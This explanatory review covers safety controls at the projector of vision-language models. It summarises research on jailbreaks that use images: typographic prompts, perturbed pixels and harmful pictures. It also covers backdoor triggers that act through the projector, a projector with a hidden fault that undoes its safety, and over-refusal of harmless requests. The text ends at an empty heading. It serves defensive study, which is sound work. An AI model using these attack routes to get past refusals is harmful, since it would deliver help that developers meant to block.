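# Safety controls at the vision-language projector: can they hold as a defence?

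## What is the projector, and why put a safety control there?

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and writes an answer. Developers usually build one by connecting an existing vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of feature vectors, to an existing language model. To connect them, they train a small module called the projector, which some papers call an adapter or a connector.

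Many language models are trained to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or violence. Image input gives users new ways around those refusals, and researchers have tried to block these at the projector by retraining it or attaching a filter to it. Whether such controls can hold depends a good deal on what the projector does, which is simple enough to write down in full.

### How the three parts fit together

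Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give the design in its barest form, since the projector is the only part they train. The encoder E turns an image x into n vectors, one for each patch of the image. The projector P maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The results are the image tokens Z:

Z = P(E(x))

The language model looks up its own vectors, emb(q), for the words of the question q. Its input is the image tokens Z followed by these vectors, [Z; emb(q)]. It processes the image tokens "exactly as if they were token embeddings", that is, as if they were words.

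Unlike a text token, which comes from a fixed vocabulary, an image token can be any point in the space. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-MLLM*, trace much of the weakness of these models to that difference, because an attacker can shift an image token by a tiny amount in a chosen direction but can only swap one text token for another. The projector also produces the same image tokens whatever the user asks, since q does not appear in P(E(x)).

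The standard example is LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Most of the direct evidence on projector defences comes from this model or close relatives with about 7 billion parameters, so its dimensions are worth knowing. Its encoder, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers. (The encoder also produces one summary vector for the whole image, but the projector normally never receives it.) The language model, Vicuna, needs vectors of length 4,096, and the projector gets there in two layers:

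P(v) = W₂ · GELU(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

GELU is a fixed function applied to each number. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. W₁ is a table of 4,096 × 1,024 weights and W₂ is one of 4,096 × 4,096. With the two bias vectors, b₁ and b₂, the projector has 20,979,712 parameters, which is 0.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model. The proportion can be far smaller, as in Lee and colleagues' system, where a projector of 50 million parameters connects to a language model of 743 billion, or less than 0.01%.

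### What developers train, and when

The usual recipe has two stages and goes back to the first LLaVA model, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. In the first stage the model sees images with captions. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, meaning that their weights do not change, and training adjusts the projector until the language model gives the right caption a high probability. The LLaVA team compare this to training a "visual tokenizer" for a frozen language model. In the second stage the data are questions and conversations about images, and the language model learns along with the projector. For LLaVA-1.5 the figures were these:

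| | Stage 1: alignment | Stage 2: instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 558,000 image–caption pairs | 665,000 examples, mostly image conversations |
| Vision encoder | frozen | frozen |
| Projector | trained | trained |
| Language model | frozen | trained |
| Time on eight A100 chips | about 6 hours | about 20 hours |

Training recipes vary. MiniGPT-4, another early open model, trains only the connecting layer, and some recipes unfreeze the encoder too. But the two-stage pipeline is still standard, according to Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), who examined the first stage in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*. In an experiment with a smaller language model (1.4 billion parameters), they found that 10 to 20% of the caption data brings most of the benefit. They also averaged the weights of two projectors trained on different caption sets, in various proportions,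 and the mixtures worked about as well as the originals or slightly better. When the projectors had started from different random weights, however, the half-and-half mixture failed almost completely. They conclude that the first stage does a coarse job, moving image vectors into a region the language model can use, and that many different projectors do it equally well. In principle, that leaves a defender some room to pick a safer projector among those that serve ordinary tasks equally well.

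### Four kinds of harmful input

The simplest test is a harmful text request with an image attached. The image may show the subject of the request, show something unrelated, or be blank. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* that even a blank image makes harmful answers more common.

A typographic attack moves the request out of the text and into the picture. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) prints a forbidden request as words in an image and sends it with a neutral instruction to continue what the image shows. The text alone contains nothing for the language model to refuse. The attacker needs no special knowledge of the model and almost no computing power.

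Perturbed images take more work. The attacker starts from an ordinary image x and looks for a small change δ such that the model complies with a harmful request when given x + δ. No pixel may change by more than a set limit ε, often 8/255, which is about 3% of a pixel's range and hard to see. Finding δ normally requires gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the answer, and computing them requires a copy of the model's weights. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) calls this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers.

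In the last kind, the image is harmful and the question is innocent, usually a request to describe the picture. Zhao and colleagues use 10,631 images of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives, insulting gestures and bloody scenes, and 5,600 pornographic images. A model passes if it declines to answer. This is closer to content moderation than to a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to answer a request it is trained to refuse). The standard is debatable, since many users would consider it a fault if a model refused to describe a photograph of a cigarette.

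### Benchmarks and measures

Four sets of test cases come up again and again:

- HADES, from Li and colleagues, has 750 harmful instructions in five scenarios, such as violence and financial crime, each with a matching photograph. The name also covers their attack, which combines typography, a generated image and optimised noise.
- FigStep comes with 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics, for conversion into typographic images.
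- MM-SafetyBench, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question comes with three images (a generated picture, a typographic one, and the two combined), which makes 5,040 pairs.
- JailBreakV-28K has 20,000 jailbreaks written as text and 8,000 that use the image, as described by Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), who test a projector defence on it in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*.

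The older sets are still used. For example, the benchmark in *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) takes questions from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and expresses them through photographs of relevant scenes.

Averages over these sets can mislead. More than two thirds of JailBreakV-28K tests attacks in the text, which a projector never handles. MM-SafetyBench includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, which are mostly harmless in themselves. LLaVA-1.5 "fails" 92% of the financial questions without an image, compared with 5% of those on illegal activity, so an overall average is a poor measure of how a model handles dangerous requests.

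Three measures appear in the results. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. For N attempts with answers y₁ to y_N, and a judge model J that labels each answer, Li and colleagues compute it as

attack success rate = (number of answers yᵢ that J labels harmful) / N

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) calculates its unsafe rate with the same formula and the same judge, the model Beaver-dam-7B. Lower is safer for both rates. The defence success rate is the share of harmful inputs that the tested model refuses or answers safely, so higher is safer.

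Subtracting a defence success rate from 100% gives a comparable attack success rate only if the judge and the test cases are the same. Zhao and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge, and Lu and colleagues use models based on LLaVA. For LLaVA-1.5 with no defence, under the FigStep attack, Lu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 36%, while Zhao and colleagues report a defence success rate of 43%, which would imply an attack success rate of 57%. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across papers.

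Another problem is that a model that misreads the picture and writes something irrelevant scores as safe on all three measures. This matters especially for defences that alter the image tokens. Li and colleagues allowed for this in their typographic tests by prompting open models up to five times, until the model had read the key word correctly, but not every evaluation does so.

### The case for the projector

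The best argument for putting a control here is that, by the formula, an image can affect the answer only through Z. The language model cannot recover information that the projector has removed, so if the projector maps two images to the same tokens, the model cannot tell them apart, whatever an attacker did to the pixels. One control would then cover every image, including attacks that nobody has yet invented. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off), makes the same structural point from the attacker's side. The difference between a clean image and one with a trigger reaches the language model only through the projector's output, which makes the module a "distinct bottleneck of vulnerability".

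Training the projector also takes relatively little compute. The first stage of LLaVA-1.5 took 48 chip-hours, against 160 for the second, and work by Gröger and colleagues suggests that much less data would be enough. The saving is smaller than the figure of 0.3% suggests, because a training signal based on the model's answers still has to travel back through the whole language model, even if none of its weights change. Some methods avoid this. For example, one step of Lu and colleagues' defence compares the projector's outputs for a clean and a perturbed image without using the language model. A retrained projector also adds no compute when the model runs, unlike a second model that checks every answer.

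Changing only the projector also leaves the output probabilities for text-only inputs exactly as they were, including those for refusals, because such inputs do not pass through it. Safety training of the language model itself does not guarantee this. In LLaVA-1.5, the second training stage has already altered Vicuna, so retraining the projector afterwards preserves the behaviour of the altered model, which may be less cautious than the original. Keeping the language model frozen throughout preserves the original's text-only behaviour completely, and such designs are workable. For example, the 743-billion-parameter model of Lee and colleagues scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of questions about images, and 42.3% without the images.

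### Three conditions

This argument is based on how the model's components are connected. It yields a working defence only if three things are true of actual models.

A safety control at the projector can work only if it can recognise or neutralise harm there. Lee and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier scored 0.96 at separating object from background in their projector's output, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and that the 78 layers of the language model added at most 0.03. This gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that the projector's output can already carry recognisable objects. But harm often depends on more than the object shown. A picture of a kitchen knife is harmless with a question about sharpening but may not be with a question about injuring someone, and the projector has no access to the question.

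A control at the projector works as a defence only if attackers also cannot bypass it. Text does not pass through the projector, so a control there can act on a harmful written request only indirectly, by changing the image tokens that accompany it. An attacker who has the weights can mount an adaptive attack, optimising a new perturbed image against the retrained projector. Results on older attacks do not show whether the projector would resist this. Some architectures have no single projector to guard.

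Finally, the control must not make the model much less useful. A projector that turned every image into the same 576 tokens would defeat every attack that relies on an image's content, but the model could no longer tell images apart. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about images and its over-refusal rate, which is how often it turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Freezing the language model can also make it less useful. In the experiments behind *VILA* (2023), a family of vision-language models, freezing did not reduce accuracy on questions asked without examples, but it made the model worse at learning from examples in the prompt, and the developers chose to train the language model instead.

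## Does the loss of safety arise at the projector?

Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, refuses most openly harmful requests, but LLaVA-1.5 often complies with the same requests when an image comes with them. Researchers have two explanations. The modality-gap explanation is that the model's ability to refuse is intact but works properly only on input that resembles text, and the projector's image tokens lie too far from the word vectors. The weight-damage explanation is that the second training stage, which also changes the language model, weakens its ability to refuse.

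A better projector can move image tokens closer to text but cannot repair weights elsewhere in the model, so whether it works as a defence depends on which explanation is right. Testing the model on text alone can help tell them apart. If the gap between image and text tokens is the whole problem, a vision-language model should be as safe as its original language model when there is no image. If training has damaged the weights, the model should be less safe even on text alone.

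### Does a larger gap go with less safety?

Yang and colleagues measured the modality gap, the distance between the regions that image tokens and text tokens occupy, in several open models. They used the modality integration rate (MIR), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024. At each of the K layers of the language model, it takes the vectors at the image positions and at the text positions, rescales them so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, and discards outliers. It then computes a distance between the two clouds of vectors:

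D = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½)

Here μᵥ and μₜ are the average image and text vectors, and Σᵥ and Σₜ are covariance matrices, which describe how each cloud spreads. The first term grows as the centres move apart and the second as the shapes differ. MIR is the logarithm of the sum over all layers:

MIR = log(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_K)

Across the models, MIR after fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 with the unsafe rate on HADES requests paired with web photographs. MIR after pretraining, when only the projector has changed, correlated at 0.78 with the unsafe rate of the finished model. The two MIR values correlated at 0.93 with each other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap begins in pretraining, persists through fine-tuning and is a key factor in the loss of safety.

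This is weak evidence of causation. They list MIR values for only six checkpoints, one of which they trained with their own defence. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The six are also not independent, since four are LLaVA models that share two pretraining runs. The LLaVA models with the smaller gap also have the larger language model (13 billion parameters rather than 7 billion), which could make them safer for other reasons.

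### What happens when the projector closes the gap?

An intervention is more informative, and Yang and colleagues made one. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the projector's pretraining. For an image with m image tokens v and a caption with n word vectors t, the total loss is

L = L_caption + α · (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

L_caption is the usual loss for predicting the caption. The penalty is the average squared distance between every image token and every word vector. It starts much larger than the caption loss, so the weight α scales it down to the same size during a warm-up and then stays fixed. The method needs no safety data and adds about 5% to training time.

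Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as fine-grained matching, but it does not match particular patches to particular words. If t̄ is the average of the caption's word vectors, then for any image token v

(1/n) Σ_b ‖v − t_b‖² = ‖v − t̄‖² + (1/n) Σ_b ‖t_b − t̄‖²

The language model is frozen at this stage, so the last term is constant. The penalty therefore pulls all the image tokens towards one point, the centre of the caption, and only the caption loss keeps them distinct. A strong enough penalty would erase the differences between patches.

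The main test used a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B whose second training stage uses LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the language model's full weights. The table gives unsafe rates in percent. The last column shows the share of the gap between the undefended model and text-only Vicuna that ReGap closes.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA, undefended | LLaVA with ReGap | Share removed |
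|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated image with optimised noise | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 12% |
| HADES, perturbed image | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 | 34% |
| HADES, web photograph | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 | 39% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, typographic | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 | 16% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both combined | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 0% |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 | under 1% |
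| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 15% |

On average, the image version is 50.4 − 12.4 = 38.0 points less safe than text-only Vicuna, and ReGap recovers 50.4 − 44.8 = 5.6 of those points, or about 15%. ReGap helps most on HADES, where the harmful request is in the text, and does almost nothing on FigStep, where the request is only in the picture. This makes sense because ReGap moves image tokens closer to word vectors in general, which does not convert a picture of a sentence into the sentence's text.

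The comparison is a little unfair to ReGap. The text-only figures come from the original Vicuna, which has had no training on images, so the 38 points include any loss from damage to the language model's weights, which a change to the projector could not have recovered.

Even so, the gap cannot be the main thing that determines safety across these models. ReGap lowered LLaVA's MIR after fine-tuning from 3.81 to 1.85, the lowest of the six checkpoints. ShareGPT4V, which has the same architecture but was trained on better captions, has a larger gap (2.53) and no defence, yet its average unsafe rate is 39.5%, lower than ReGap's 44.8%.

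Yang and colleagues also tried the penalty in other places. On HADES with web photographs, the undefended model's unsafe rate is 68.3%. Penalising the distance at the input layer lowered it to 52.0%, compared with 63.2% for the first three layers, 63.5% for the last layer, and 67% when they applied the penalty during fine-tuning. They chose the input layer because the projector's output is the most direct target, and the results support that choice. However, the comparison does not show that the loss of safety arises at the input, because a penalty on a deeper layer also has to work through the projector, only less directly.

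ReGap reduced usefulness only slightly. The reported average score on ten ordinary benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5, although the ten printed scores average 47.1 and 46.5. The largest drop was in reading text in images, from 58.2 to 55.6 on TextVQA. ReGap also worked better when combined with SimCLIP, a hardened encoder trained to give clean and perturbed images similar features, than either did alone. SimCLIP reduced the average unsafe rate to 44.2% by itself and to 33.5% with ReGap. The combination also lowered the unsafe rate on FigStep, to 44.0%, but left the model far less safe than text-only Vicuna.

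### Correcting the shift inside the language model

The modality-gap explanation gets stronger support from work that corrects the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer, without changing the projector. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 openly harmful questions from VLSafe, a dataset that pairs them with harmless pictures. The model's answers were unsafe 61.5% of the time with the original picture, 56.9% with a blank one and 1.9% with no picture. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states at the last input token, inputs with and without images formed clearly separate groups.

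Their correction is called CMRM (cross-modality representation manipulation). Let h₀ be the hidden state for the question with its real image, hₜ the state for the question alone, and h_c the state for the question with a meaningless image. The difference hₜ − h_c estimates what the mere presence of an image takes away, and the method adds it back:

h* = h₀ + α(hₜ − h_c)

With α = 1 and the difference recomputed for each request, the unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. A single average correction for the whole dataset gave a rate of 5.4%. No weights changed. Scores on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell by about two points.

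This is good evidence that LLaVA's refusals of plain requests survive vision training, and that the image's effect on the hidden states suppresses them. The formula also shows why the test favoured the correction. If the real image is blank, then h₀ = h_c, and with α = 1 the corrected state is exactly hₜ, the state the model would have had without an image. VLSafe's questions do not depend on their pictures, so the correction can remove the image's effect with little harm to the answers.

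CMRM was less effective on harder tests. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their own benchmarks, it reduced the average unsafe rate only from 50.4% to 45.2%, about as much as ReGap did. On FigStep, the rate rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. FigStep's text is harmless, so the text-only state contains no refusal for CMRM to restore.

CMRM also corrects layers throughout the language model, which a projector cannot easily do. Liu and colleagues got their best results by correcting all 32 layers (4.3% unsafe in that experiment), while correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9% unsafe. A projector directly controls only the input to the first layer, so it would have to produce image tokens that still convey the picture but do not cause the shift in later layers.

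### Damage to the language model's weights

The best evidence for weight damage comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They wanted to know whether a model loses safety even when its training data contain nothing harmful. They took the LLaVA training data, removed every example that a safety classifier (LLaMA-Guard-3) or a detector of explicit images flagged, and followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with LLaMA-2 Chat 7B as the language model. They then compared the model before and after:

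| Measure | LLaMA-2 Chat | After vision training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, text only | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack success rate, with images | not applicable | 96.2% |
| Harmless questions refused | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| Average on seven language benchmarks | 51.4% | 51.4% |

Since text-only requests bypass the projector, the rise from 10.4% to 54.4% must come from the language model's weights, and no projector could undo it. Filtering the data did not prevent the rise, and the model's general language ability did not suffer. The same happened with Vicuna (11.6% to 58.7%).

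These figures seem to contradict the 1.9% that Liu and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Lee and colleagues' average depends mostly on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where attack success rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. Liu and colleagues also found that LLaVA did worse on jailbreak prompts without an image (12.7% unsafe), and that adding an image made less difference there, raising the rate to 21.5%. Vision training may weaken refusals mainly when a request is disguised, while adding an image may weaken them mainly when the request is plain. The two teams also used different judge models, so this is only a plausible reading.

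Lee and colleagues then looked for the damage in particular layers. Earlier work had identified "safety layers" in aligned language models, a band of middle layers whose hidden states differ most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. In LLaMA-2 Chat these are layers 6 to 14. Lee and colleagues gave the model harmful questions before and after vision training and compared its hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in the safety layers and about 0.2 near the final layer.

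They describe this as a change in the safety layers' weights, but they measured hidden states. Changes in early layers carry over into later ones, so the hidden states would diverge with depth no matter which layers' weights had changed. The pattern therefore does not show that the change was specific to layers 6 to 14.

Freezing layers during the second stage is a better test. The figures below are percentages, and the last column is accuracy on ordinary questions about images.

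| Layers frozen | Attack success, text only | Attack success, with images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Only freezing the safety layers helped, even though the top band contains almost twice as many layers. This shows that changes in layers 6 to 14 cause roughly a third of the text-only damage. The gain was much smaller with images.

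The reverse also occurred. When Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples with images into the second stage, attack success with images fell from 96.2% to 3.1%, but on text alone it stayed high, at 44.8%. One change helped mainly with text and the other mainly with images, which suggests that vision training causes two separate losses. (Their figures for images may be inflated. They report 96.4% on MM-SafetyBench for a model very like the one on which Yang and colleagues, with a different judge, measured 30 to 36%.)

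Results from MiniGPT-4, whose language model stays frozen throughout, support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 48 to 60% when it received HADES requests with images, compared with 26.1% for text-only Vicuna. The comparison is loose because the versions of Vicuna may differ, but it suggests that image tokens can weaken refusals even when the language model is unchanged.

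### Can the input alone bring refusals back?

If the model can still refuse, some input should be able to trigger refusals for harmful images too. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, trained two kinds of such input without changing the model's weights. The textual kind, for LLaVA-1.5, is a sequence of 100 learned vectors inserted between the image tokens and the question. The visual kind is a fixed pattern added to the pixels of every image.

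The training set had only 1,000 pairs of images and questions. In 400 pairs, the image was harmful and the target answer was a refusal. Another 400 had harmless images but similarly worded questions, so that the learned input could not rely on the wording. The remaining 200 were ordinary. For all the harmless pairs, the target was the answer the model would have given anyway.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, no defence | With visual tensor | With textual tensor | Harmless requests refused (none / visual / textual) |
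|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 0% / 6.3% / 1.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 0.5% / 5.8% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% | 0.3% / 7.8% / 0.5% |

The gains extended to kinds of harmful images absent from the training set, such as political and privacy-related ones. They were largest for the vision-language model built on the language model with the strongest safety training, as one would expect if the tensors rely on the language model's existing refusal behaviour.

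This is encouraging for a projector defence. The learned vectors are the same for every request, so they cannot indicate which images are harmful. That information has to come from the request, and the matched wording in the training set suggests that much of it comes through the image tokens. This fits the finding that simple concepts are already readable in the projector's output. The visual pattern also works through an unmodified projector, so some possible image tokens do trigger refusals. But LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse about half of the harmful requests, and these experiments did not test whether an attacker who knows the tensors could cancel them.

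Li, Yao and colleagues also went through Llama-3.2-11B-Vision layer by layer, comparing pairs of harmless requests with pairs made up of a harmless and a harmful one. For text, the two kinds of pair began to differ at about layer 9, and the difference peaked near layer 20. When the harm was in the image, they did not differ in layers 9 to 20. Adding a tensor to the input changed the hidden states for harmful images much more than those for harmless ones, and this contrast grew over the same layers. They conclude that the tensors activate the model's textual safety layers. The overlap is suggestive, but any method that makes a model refuse harmful images has to make their hidden states differ from those of harmless images at some layer. Switching those layers off and seeing whether the tensors still worked would be a stronger test.

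### Refusals that depend on text

In a third account, *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that vision-language models judge safety before they have understood the picture. They found that the attention heads (the units that move information between positions) that matter most for refusing harmful inputs are mainly in early layers. Removing the top five from LLaVA-1.5-7B raised attack success by 59 points on inputs that the model had previously refused. In MiniGPT-v2, a related model, harmful and harmless inputs became clearly distinguishable only in the middle layers, at around layer 15. If they are right, a projector would help by making harm recognisable earlier, which is harder than moving image tokens closer to words.

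Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, examined ten newer models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They found 48 to 130 neurons in each model that drive refusal of harmful text. Fixing these neurons at their values for harmless requests lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by 43 points on average. Using the same search with harmful images, they found 0 to 9 neurons per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect on new images.

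Suppressing the text neurons still lowered refusals by 20 points on average when the harm was in the picture and the question was neutral. Most of the models also refused pictures of harmful text more often than harmful photographs. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the text pictures and 57.8% of the photographs. Newer models evidently read the words in an image and treat them much like typed words, which LLaVA-1.5 mostly fails to do. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not examine the projector, so their results do not show whether the response to photographs is lost there or later.

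They also found that attaching an image to a harmful request changed the refusal rate very little in most of these models. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, refused 99.6% of the requests without an image and 98.1% with a harmful image. The large loss of safety in LLaVA-1.5 is therefore not typical of recent models, at least for the 472 requests in this test, which the team chose because models consistently refuse them as text.

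### An image can also make a model stricter

Both explanations are about losing refusals, but an image can also add them, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones to 17 open models, with and without a plain white image. Five of the models could run with reasoning on or off, which made 22 settings in total. The blank image clearly made 10 settings stricter and 7 looser.

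Their analysis separates two things that a single refusal rate mixes up. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and c is its threshold for refusing. A lower c means the model refuses more requests of both kinds. In 16 of the 22 settings, the blank image changed c more than it changed d′. Wherever refusals changed clearly on both harmful and harmless requests, they moved in the same direction.

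Vision training may have a similar effect. If one counts every unsuccessful attack in Lee and colleagues' text-only results as a refusal, H falls from 89.6% to 45.6% and F from 68.0% to 19.6% after training. d′ then falls only from 0.79 to 0.75, while c rises from −0.86 to 0.48. The calculation is rough, because an unsuccessful attack is not always a refusal and the harmful and harmless questions come from different benchmarks. But it suggests that the model became more willing to answer both kinds of question and lost little of its ability to tell them apart.

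The blank-image results are hard to explain by the modality gap alone. The presence of image tokens does matter, because an ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the white image, while filler text of the same length usually did not. But if distance from text simply switched refusals off, no model should become stricter, and some did. The clearest case is a pair of LLaVA-1.5-7B checkpoints with the same architecture, called Mixed and Clean. Only Mixed was fine-tuned on data that included safety examples with images.

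| Checkpoint | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61.8% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 4.8% |
| Mixed | 87.2% | 95.4% | 56.8% | 71.9% |

Zhang and colleagues then prevented every later position in the language model from attending to the image tokens. In the Clean checkpoint, the image had lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 31.9 points, and blocking attention restored 25.8 of them. In the Mixed checkpoint, the image had raised the rate by 8.5 points, and blocking attention removed 4.6 of them. Much of the effect in both checkpoints therefore depends on the language model attending to the image tokens, and fine-tuning determines whether this leads to more refusals or fewer.

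Fine-tuning normally changes both the projector and the language model, so the comparison does not show which of the two reverses the effect. Swapping the two checkpoints' projectors and repeating the test would help to separate them. If the Clean model refused more often with the Mixed projector, that would be direct evidence that a projector alone can restore refusals.

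## How much can training the projector alone change?

When the language model is frozen, a newly trained projector can change its behaviour only through the image tokens, so these experiments give the cleanest measure of what the projector can do by itself. In one, a projector enabled a text-only model about 15,000 times its size to process images. In another, a projector made a model respond safely to nearly all of a set of harmful requests, but it also contained a hidden fault that undid this.

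### Giving sight to a text-only model

The 743-billion-parameter model in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* is GLM-5.2, which has no image input of its own. Lee and colleagues connected it to the 417-million-parameter encoder of another model, Kimi K2.6. Their projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one of 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 numbers, and two layers then turn that into an image token of length 6,144. The two layers need about 4,608 × 4,608 + 4,608 × 6,144 ≈ 49.5 million weights. In the released version, described in Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the encoder and the language model are byte-identical to the originals. (Baseten is the company where the team works.)

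Training began with questions and answers about images and ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for good answers to maths problems shown as images. The results below are in percent. MMMU and MMMU-Pro contain exam-style questions, and BLINK contains visual perception tasks.

| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2 without the image | GLM-5.2 with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
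| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

GLM-5.2 can answer many MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone, so the right baseline is its score without the image. Seeing the image raised that score by 14.5 points. The gain was 17.2 points for Nemotron-3-Ultra, another large language model, and 21.0 points for GLM-5.3. Scores on tasks with several images hardly improved. Training had used only one image at a time, and when GLM-5.2 received several, 44.5% of its responses contained no readable answer, compared with 1.7% without images.

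Most of the ability comes from the language model. Lee and colleagues fitted projectors of about the same size to four Qwen3 models, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 31.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 45.3% for the 14-billion one, though the 32-billion one scored 43.4%. Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, an earlier account of the project, reports that the model named Stephen Hawking from a photograph 26% of the time, although his name appeared nowhere in the projector's training data. GLM-5.2 had already learned about Hawking, and the projector let it use that knowledge when shown his picture. A projector might connect harmful images to a model's existing refusals in the same way. But it can also enable abilities that nobody trained or tested, such as identifying people from photographs.

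The projector can also learn narrow skills. Lee and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's projector further on 1,000 examples of one visual task at a time. Accuracy on the matching BLINK task rose from 26.2% to 56.4% for finding corresponding points in two pictures, and from 57.8% to 84.4% for judging visual similarity. Accuracy on the other 13 BLINK tasks never fell by more than 0.2 points. A defender would want a specific change like this with few side effects. However, each result comes from a single training run, and none of the tasks involved refusing requests.

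### What the language model receives

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a projector delivers recognisable objects, rather than only simple visual features from which the language model works out the objects. Their linear classifier had an AUC of 0.96 at the projector's output, and the language model's layers added almost nothing to that score. An AUC of 0.96 means that the classifier has a 96% chance of ranking a random patch showing an object above a random patch of background.

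The team also tried to read words from the hidden states at the image positions. The usual tool, the logit lens, compares a hidden state directly with the vectors the model uses to choose its output words, which assumes that early layers already use the output layer's coordinates. On pictures of a dog on grass, the team found "dog" only in the middle layers with this tool. If that assumption held, the result would suggest that the language model does most of the translation from image features to words. A Jacobian lens corrects for the assumption by estimating how a change in the hidden state would affect each word's final score. With this lens, the team found "dog" on the dog's patches from layer 12. In a control that compared "dog" with "cat" on twelve photographs, they could distinguish the two from the first layer.

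The team got more direct evidence by changing the hidden states. Adding the "cat" direction at the image positions of dog pictures made "cat" a more likely answer than "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Other directions of the same size did this in at most one trial, and adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question never did. In the Qwen3 models, the same method changed at most one answer in twelve, and there was no comparable early signal. These findings may therefore not extend beyond GLM-5.2.

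However, the classifier separated objects from background, not harmful content from harmless content. Its score also does not show how much the projector contributed, because the encoder's vectors may already separate objects from background.

The image tokens did not resemble words at the input. The average image token and the average text token were almost at right angles there, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, which rose to 0.91 by the last layer. The closest word vector to an image token was, on average, about as close as it would be to a random vector (0.059 compared with 0.057). A language model can therefore understand a picture despite a wide modality gap at the input. These experiments did not test whether the gap weakens refusals.

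### An unintended effect on reasoning

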